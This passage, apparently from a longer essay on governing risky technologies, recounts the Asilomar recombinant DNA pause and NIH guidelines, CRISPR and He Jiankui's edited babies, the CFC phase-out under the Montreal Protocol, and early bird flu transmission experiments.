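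The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one experiment in a thousand lets some bacteria out, and that escaped bacteria of a weakened strain have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving long enough to spread. If the two chances are independent, one experiment in a billion would lead to spread. A laboratory with such a strain could relax some of its physical precautions and still be safer than before. Berg and colleagues expected the new strains to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", but they told researchers to test the strains rigorously before relying on them. The participants also agreed to share the strains freely, which made it easier to comply.

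The conference still ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The organisers described all their risk levels as provisional. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and recognised that many of the dangers might prove less serious than they suspected.

### The guidelines of 1976 and their relaxation

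NIH took another 16 months to turn the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of scientists who thought they had finished. The guidelines that NIH (1976) issued on 23 June were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment, as Talbot, an NIH official, explains.

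The guidelines came just over three years after the Gordon Conference. Until then, scientists had relied on a voluntary pause and then on voluntary precautions, which could not have lasted much longer. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Meanwhile, opponents in several towns were threatening local bans.

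NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. The guidelines applied to its own laboratories and to anyone it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they supported. Companies did little recombinant DNA research at the time, and according to Johnson most chose to comply. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none became law.

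Fredrickson thought that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. Too few experts on infection had helped write them. Such experts could have told the molecular biologists how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain most laboratories used, was to become an epidemic germ. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. Environmental law, lawsuits, public hearings and demands from critics slowed the revision, and the guidelines barely changed for thirty months while the science advanced.

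The version of the guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and included a procedure for further changes. NIH relaxed the rules twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies. That year David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

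The guidelines were the sort of decision Collingridge recommended, because officials could reverse them when they learned more. Even so, officials took five years to exempt most of the work.

### Disputes about Asilomar's success

Asilomar is famous as a success. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. By then, most experiments were no longer subject to special rules, and some were taught in good high schools. These unregulated experiments are the best evidence that the danger was small, because strict containment cannot explain why they caused no harm.

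But if the danger was small, the pause probably prevented very little harm. Its success was getting competing scientists to stop and then agree on rules that officials could later relax. Nobody knows whether the scientists would have kept to a pause that lasted years, or one that covered their most valuable experiments.

The pause also had drawbacks. Fredrickson defended the scientists' caution as honourable, but thought it provoked an overreaction that "gravely obstructed" what followed. According to Distillations magazine, Berg said on television in March 1977, during the worst of the controversy, that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

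Some critics object to what the conference left out. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who argues that the organisers had to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses because they wanted support for voluntary controls under NIH. Berg (2004) defended the omission in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, arguing that those uses were still far off, whereas laboratories were already planning the experiments, and that three days were barely enough to deal with safety.

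This reply is fair for gene therapy and modified crops, but weaker for weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the new Biological Weapons Convention, yet it had recently begun a huge secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in that programme. Participants thought the convention had dealt with the problem. In June 1982 NIH's committee likewise decided that its guidelines did not need to forbid using recombinant DNA for weapons, because the convention already did.

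Another complaint is that the scientists judged their own work. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. Money made the conflict of interest worse. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

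Berg answers that the public trusted the scientists because they raised the alarm themselves and gave up experiments they wanted to do. The rules also turned out too strict, whereas self-interested judges would be expected to make them too lax. Including outsiders would still have helped, because experts on infection could have made the rules more accurate. At the end of 1978, the government added 14 members to NIH's committee, including six who were not biologists.

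### How often early warnings are false alarms

The fears about recombinant DNA were largely a false alarm, so scientists asked to pause again might fairly ask how many warnings end the same way. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a nonexistent or very minor danger, and judged only four of these claims correct.

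Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the 88 as real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Another 32 were undecided because scientists still disagreed or lacked evidence. In 11 cases someone had raised an alarm but no regulator had acted on it. In seven, critics had looked at only one of several risks, and in six, reducing one risk would have increased another.

The review is good evidence against the people who made those claims, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner began with alleged mistakes, many from a handful of books, rather than with a sample of warnings. They also counted a case only if a government had acted and there was at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. This excludes the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism, because no government restricted the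 vaccine. Most people would still call the claim a false alarm, and it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

The result also depends on how the undecided cases turn out. Of the cases Hansen and Tickner classified as real or false, one in eight was false. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that an earlier version of the study, which also found four false alarms in 88 cases, counted many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently but think their main finding would stand. Recombinant DNA is not on their list, though it might well have been a fifth false alarm.

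Swine flu, one of their four cases, is a useful comparison because it also dates from 1976. Early that year a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. An adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some others thought distributing it after that point would take too long, as it had in 1957, when the flu arrived before most people could get a dose. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

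NIH could loosen its guidelines after a false alarm, but nobody could undo 40 million injections. Storing the vaccine would have let officials decide later whether to use it, though they might then have responded too late to a real epidemic.

### CRISPR and the summit of 2015

In 2012 biochemists showed how to turn CRISPR-Cas9, part of the immune system of bacteria, into a tool for editing genes. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen piece of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, the gene changes or stops working. In *CRISPR Democracy*, Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff (2015) wrote that gene editing showed many signs of being cheaper, faster and more accurate than the older recombinant methods.

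Doctors can use genome editing to treat a patient's blood or liver cells, and the change ends with that patient. If somebody edits an embryo and a baby develops from it, the change can also reach the child's eggs or sperm and pass to later generations. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing. A mistake can harm people who do not yet exist. The embryo may also become a mosaic, in which some cells carry the change and others do not.

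People had worried about changing the human germline long before it became practical. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Scientists therefore had decades to think about the ethics, although few could have guessed in 2010 how soon an ordinary laboratory would have the tool to do it.

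In April 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos, which they had chosen because they could not develop into babies. The method often failed, and it cut some DNA in the wrong place. Baltimore and others had already called for a wide public discussion, and that December he chaired an international summit in Washington that the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted.

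The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to make a genome-edited baby until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable. They wanted laboratory research to continue, including on embryos that nobody would implant. In their statement, they assigned no one to monitor fertility clinics and did not say how anyone would know when society agreed.

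Hurlbut and colleagues had argued before the summit that Asilomar was a poor model for governing gene editing. Scientists at Asilomar could reduce most of the problem to a question about safety. Biologists can test whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but they cannot determine by experiment whether parents should choose their children's genes.

### He Jiankui's experiment and China's response

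In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for the second summit, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He said he had used CRISPR to make twin girls resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on, so the girls had run the risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

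He Jiankui kept his genome-editing experiment from the public until after the babies were born. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, but none raised a public alarm. David Baltimore called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists.

Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden the use of gene-edited embryos for pregnancy since 2003, but breaking them was not in itself a crime, so prosecutors relied on an existing law against practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then added provisions on human genes and embryos to its civil code. From March 2021, more than two years after He's announcement, its criminal law also made it an offence to implant a gene-edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison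 for the worst cases.

He Jiankui has returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

The 2015 summit made the response to He Jiankui's experiment quicker. Scientists did not have to begin by arguing about whether anyone should have created genome-edited babies, because the summit's published statement already covered that question, and almost nobody defended him. The statement may also have deterred others, since no other scientist was known to have repeated the experiment by the spring of 2025. That is weak evidence, because existing laws and the difficulty of editing embryos safely could explain it just as well.

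The summit failed to stop He Jiankui, the one person determined to go ahead. Its participants could have agreed on whom scientists should tell if they heard of such a plan. A confidential report to his university, his hospital or the health ministry might have prevented the pregnancies. Once the girls were born, officials could punish him and deter others, but they could not undo the edits.

### Calls for a ten-year moratorium, 2025 and 2026

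On 27 May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on making babies from edited embryos, eggs or sperm. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their reasons, including safety, the lack of a compelling medical need and the danger of eugenics. The organisations also worried that a premature attempt would discredit the rest of genetic medicine.

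The organisations calling for the moratorium also asked governments to strengthen their bans, universities and funders to deny rewards to anyone who does unauthorised work, and suppliers to restrict access to the equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out, but the organisations hope it will guide legislatures.

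The American company Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, was pursuing the same goal. That November, the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and criticised commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal. They rejected the claim that the technology is ready, because nobody has shown that it works without harmful effects.

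Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued again for waiting at least ten years. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members sell treatments for patients and stand to lose from a scandal over edited babies. This helps explain why an industry group wants a stricter ban, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

Governments do not all agree on whether to allow heritable editing. In November 2026 a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria discussed under what circumstances, if any, South Africa should allow it.

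Cobb, who attended a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, thinks people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, as biologists have begun to do with mirror bacteria. After that, he thinks, large investors are involved and it is too late to restrict development much. Yet the 300 people at the meeting did not discuss human germline editing, although the organisers had placed few limits on the subject.

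### Why the first pause was easier to keep

In 1974 only a small group of laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg, and many of their leaders could meet in one conference hall. Gene editing is now widespread, and one team with access to a fertility clinic can break a moratorium, just as one laboratory could break the physicists' pact of 1939. In a hypothetical case where a thousand teams could edit an embryo and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, the chance that none tried that year would be about 37 per cent.

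The two pauses also differed in who had to give something up. The biologists of 1974 gave up some of their own experiments for a few months and could continue the rest of their research in return. They were then able to use weakened bacteria to do much of what they had originally wanted to do. A company that exists to edit embryos can't make a similar compromise, because a ten-year moratorium would halt its entire business. The organisations calling for that moratorium mostly represent people who make other treatments and would give up very little.

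NIH paid for most of the early research on recombinant DNA, so it could set conditions without waiting for Congress. It has no similar power over embryo editing. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and NIH cannot withdraw grants from private companies that have none. Control through funding can still work on researchers in public institutions. In November 2026 Chinese authorities dismissed two researchers over a child's death in a separate gene-editing study and barred them from government science projects, according to Chinese state media. Virologists and their funders had already tested this kind of control after a voluntary pause on bird flu research in 2012.

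The law is stronger than it was in 1974, when no American statute dealt with recombinant DNA. The United States, most of Europe and many other countries now ban heritable editing, but a company or its customers can go to countries that don't. A 2026 investigation by the news outlet STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation routinely make embryos with genetic material from three people, another fertility technique that the United States prohibits.

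Berg doubted in 2004 that a conference like Asilomar could settle disputes over changing the human germline. The participants at Asilomar in 1975 disagreed about how dangerous the research was, but they all wanted it to continue safely, so they had a reason to compromise. People who think heritable editing is wrong even if it is safe have no such reason. Berg expected that only majority-rule politics could resolve such disagreements.

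## CFCs and the ozone layer, a danger found after decades of use

Four weeks before Berg's committee published its letter in July 1974, two chemists warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The biologists were pausing experiments that hardly anyone had tried, whereas CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years and factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year. Governments still ended almost all production, although developing countries had until 2010 to finish.

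### A gas chosen for its safety

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and two colleagues found that a CFC made a good refrigerant. Refrigerators of the time ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Midgley showed this at a meeting in 1930 by filling his lungs with the gas and blowing out a candle. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont sold the gas as Freon. After the Second World War manufacturers also put CFCs in spray cans and car air conditioners, and used them to clean circuit boards and make plastic foam.

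CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air all the way across the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that it presented "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas would end up.

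Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. When a CFC molecule drifts up that far, the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This destroys the ozone but leaves the chlorine unchanged, so the chlorine is a catalyst and can repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that does not react with ozone. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, so the layer can recover once the chlorine has gone.

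### From warning to treaty, 1974 to 1987

The United States acted first on spray cans, which accounted for about half of its CFC use. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported Molina and Rowland in 1976. Many shoppers had already given up sprays, and manufacturers had cheap alternatives such as pumps and other propellants. From December 1978 American companies could no longer put CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use.

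These measures did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents. Sales for those uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

Academy committees estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC production continued. Their estimate rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Nobody had yet measured a clear loss, and a cautious official in 1984 could reasonably have wondered whether this was another false alarm.

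In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It called for cooperation on research and monitoring but did not require cuts in emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was thinning every spring. October readings had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to under 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.

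No model had predicted this. NOAA (2026), the American government's atmospheric agency, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from harmless compounds, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone quickly. Molina and Rowland had been right about CFCs, but nobody had considered the reactions on these clouds, so the Academy's falling estimates had left out the place where the damage was worst.

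On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Two weeks after the signing, a team that had flown instruments into it announced that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest.

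Governments tightened the rules quickly after that. They agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the industrial countries agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring their date forward to 1996. The response took 22 years in rich countries and 36 in poor ones. It still prevented most of the harm, but only because the damage built up over many decades.

### DuPont's promise

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 its chairman promised in newspaper advertisements that the company would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This was an early if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs. But the chairman did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it.

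On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later a large panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont's critics point out that producers had by then spent more than a decade stressing the uncertainties and lobbying against controls. The company had stopped most of its research on substitutes in about 1980 and did not resume it in earnest until 1986. Producers had a replacement for the main refrigerant on sale within about five years of that restart. If they could have worked as fast earlier, it might have been ready before anyone discovered the ozone hole. Some critics add that the change of position made commercial sense, because CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin profits and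 a ban would create a market for expensive substitutes that few rivals could make.

DuPont's defenders reply that estimates of ozone loss were falling in the early 1980s and that customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal. The company helped fund atmospheric research, and in 1986 it supported international limits while European producers still opposed them. Its 1988 promise went further than the new treaty required. Many companies have fought hard to protect products that mattered less to them than CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales.

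The dates fit both accounts. DuPont responded to strong evidence within days, and by then it also expected to profit from the substitutes. The more serious charge is that it stopped researching substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and restarted only when regulation looked likely again, which lengthened the time the world needed to respond. Officials who wait for a substitute before they regulate may wait a long time, since companies have little reason to develop one until they expect a rule.

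### Why governments could withdraw a technology already in use

By 1987 CFCs were in hundreds of millions of refrigerators, but they were less entrenched than Collingridge might have feared. People depended on refrigeration, and hardly anyone cared which gas it used.

CFCs also came from only a few factories. Five companies made them in the United States, and a handful of large firms dominated production in Europe. Governments could measure how many tonnes left each plant without inspecting homes. Owners could keep their old refrigerators, and as the supply of new CFCs ran out, technicians recycled old gas or switched to substitutes. Closing factories would not stop the spread of a product that users can copy themselves, such as an open-weight AI model.

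Different industries replaced CFCs in different ways. Refrigerator makers turned first to HCFCs, which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, and then to HFCs, which contain none. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with a solvent made from orange peel, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. The treaty allowed exceptions where a substitute took longer, as with asthma inhalers. Airlines were still using halon to put out fires when negotiators discussed the matter in Bangkok in July 2026.

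HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 countries agreed to cut them as well, and 173 had ratified this Kigali Amendment by mid-2026. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the official 2022 assessment estimated that the cuts would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Midgley had replaced poisonous gases with one that harmed the ozone layer, and his successors replaced that with one that warmed the climate. Each substitute was an improvement, but each had an effect its makers had not looked for or not thought important.

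The members of the treaty agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later extended the ban to products such as refrigerators. Otherwise, a country that refused to join could have taken over production and sold to everyone else. The ban meant that staying out cut a country off from both suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. Trade restrictions are still the main sanction. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in November 2025 the members suspended a country's trading rights under the treaty for the first time, barring trade in HCFCs with North Korea.

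Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to buy many more refrigerators. The protocol let them increase their use for some years before they had to cut it. China and India still stayed out until the industrial countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of changing over, through a fund. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three United Nations bodies among those that carry out the fund's projects. Donors and recipients still argue over its size. The treaty's technical panel estimated in May 2026 that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, and several donors objected that it had left earlier money unspent. In November the members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

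The treaty was also easy to revise. Members can tighten the schedule for a gas already on the list, and the change takes effect automatically, though adding a new gas requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Expert panels report regularly on the science and the substitutes. Negotiators in 1987 could accept a cut that many scientists thought too small, because they had a quick way to enlarge it.

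The United States also had an unusually strong reason to lead. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency calculated that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if no other country cut them, so the government had little temptation to leave the work to others. Responding to many other dangers costs more, or the costs fall on a country that gains little.

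### A harm that persists after the source stops

If everyone stopped releasing a CFC today, the share of the gas left in the air after *t* years would be

share left = exp(−*t* / lifetime).

A CFC's atmospheric lifetime is the average time a molecule of it survives in the atmosphere. Standard estimates are about 52 years for CFC-11, the gas in most old foams, and 102 years for CFC-12, Midgley's refrigerant.

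| Years after emissions stop | CFC-11 left | CFC-12 left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 25 | 62% | 78% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |

These figures depend on lifetimes that scientists know only roughly. The lifetime of CFC-11 is likely between 43 and 67 years, so the share left after 50 years could be between 31 and 47 per cent.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the lasting effect of emissions during the 13 years between the warning and the treaty. If factories release the same amount of CFC-12 every year for 13 years and then stop, about seven and a half years' worth of those emissions is still in the air fifty years later. For CFC-11, the figure is nearly four and a half years' worth.

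Only about 1 per cent of the CFC-12 in the air breaks down each year, so the total keeps rising until yearly emissions fall to the amount that breaks down. American government analysts calculated in the 1980s that stabilising the amount of the main CFCs in the atmosphere would take an immediate emissions cut of about 85 per cent. The 50 per cent cut that governments agreed on in Montreal would only have slowed the rise.

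The real decline is slower than the formula suggests because emissions continue after production stops. Old insulation and landfills still leak CFCs, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) notes. Ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica peaked around 2000. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

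### The world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. The world would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, when the summer sun in cities such as Washington would have burned unprotected skin in about five minutes.

CFCs also warm the climate. In 2021 a group led by Paul Young of Lancaster University estimated that unchecked growth in CFC use would have added about 2.5°C to global temperatures by 2100. The gases themselves would have caused 1.7°C, and carbon dioxide that plants stunted by ultraviolet light failed to absorb would have caused 0.8°C. IISD, a Canadian policy institute, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

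These models probably overstate what the treaty itself achieved. Growth of 3 per cent a year from 1987 makes production ten times as large by 2065, and governments are unlikely to have let that growth continue while people were getting sunburnt in five minutes. Some would have banned CFCs later without a treaty. But CFCs last so long in the air that even a ban in, say, 2010 would have left much of the extra chlorine there for the rest of the century.

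### Tracing the missing CFC-11, 2018 to 2021

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no new production of CFC-11. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported, based on air samples from remote stations, that somebody was making it again. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but after 2012 it fell half as fast. Since natural processes remove a known share each year, the slower fall implied that emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year.

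The extra gas was more plentiful in the northern hemisphere. In Hawaii it arrived with other industrial pollutants, which suggested that it came from eastern Asia. Within weeks, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters from the *New York Times* had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was around half of the global increase. They used frequent measurements from two islands, one in South Korea and one in Japan. Whenever CFC-11 rose there, they used weather records to calculate where the air had come from. The rest of the global increase may have come from places too far from any station to show up in the measurements.

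Chinese authorities raided factories and tightened inspections. Two papers in 2021 reported that emissions had fallen steeply by 2019, worldwide and in eastern China. The treaty had no inspectors, but once scientists could trace emissions to two provinces, the government could hardly deny the problem.

The effect on ozone depends on how the CFC-11 was used. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the damage up to that point was very small. But if the gas was used in foam, most of it would escape only over many years, so production might have been about six times as large as the emissions. In that case, even if the producers gradually stopped production over the next ten years, recovery would be delayed by about two years.

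Scientists may find the next treaty breach harder to locate. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have few, especially in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries.

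### Recovery by about 2066

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

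The size of the ozone hole in a single year gives little evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually powerful polar vortex and says recovery is still on track. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* explains that wildfire smoke and volcanic particles can also enlarge the hole.

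An exemption in the treaty has become a larger worry than the illegal CFC-11. Chemical companies may still make ozone-depleting gases as feedstocks, which are raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and estimated that it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. The treaty's members had discussed feedstocks at their meeting in November 2025 but postponed a decision.

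## Bird flu transmission experiments and control through research funding, 2011 to 2026

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result, and NIH, the American funder of medical research, had helped pay for both. The dangerous products were a virus in a freezer and a written account of how to make it, which were harder to track than tonnes of CFCs leaving a few factories. For the next fifteen years the American government tried to control them mainly through its research grants.

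By 2011 H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from poultry, and it hardly ever spread between people. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people do, so a strain that spreads among ferrets might cause a human pandemic, although ferret experiments alone cannot show this for certain.

Specialists had foreseen this kind of experiment by 2004, when a committee of the US National Academies listed seven types of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone did them, including making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it infects. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which proposed a system of oversight in 2007. The government had not adopted one by 2011, so no federal rule required anyone to ask beforehand how others might misuse the ferret results.

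### From a request for secrecy to publication

On 20 December 2011 the board asked the two groups, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*, to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board was advisory and could not enforce its request. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts.

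A month later 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop transmission experiments with H5N1 for 60 days. They later extended the halt, and it lasted a year. As with the pause before Asilomar, only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders had signed the announcement.

The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, after both groups had revised their papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised text made clearer that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died, and officials had briefed the board confidentially on how the findings could help people watching for dangerous strains. The board also had no practical way to share the details with only some scientists. Gregory Breit's committee had shown sensitive physics papers to a small circle of researchers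 in 1940, nearly all in one country, but the people who needed the flu results included health officials in every country where H5N1 was infecting poultry.

The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final manuscript abroad, and granted it in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board's request.

The researchers ended their moratorium on bird flu transmission experiments in January 2013, but they had agreed that laboratories in the United States and American-funded laboratories abroad should wait for the government to settle its conditions. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government released two documents on rules for such work the following month.

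### The case for the experiments and the case against

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists hope it will help them predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Before 2011 some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals through the air. The ferret experiments showed that it could, and gave public health laboratories a list of genetic changes to look for in samples from birds and people.

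Virologists defended the method in a 2015 article in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*, arguing that altering a virus and observing the result is the only way to be certain what its genes do (The Verge Today, 2017). Without that knowledge, scientists may not understand how viruses become resistant to drugs or able to infect new hosts.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, replied in the same article that making more dangerous viruses creates a risk other research does not, because a laboratory accident could start a pandemic that kills millions. In 1977 a flu strain that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared almost unchanged, and most specialists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

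The two sides' estimates of the danger differed widely. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used records of laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory doing such work for a year had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, the chance would be between about 1 and 10 per cent. Fouchier answered that these figures did not account for the extra precautions in his laboratory, and calculated that an accident there would start a pandemic far less than once in a billion years.

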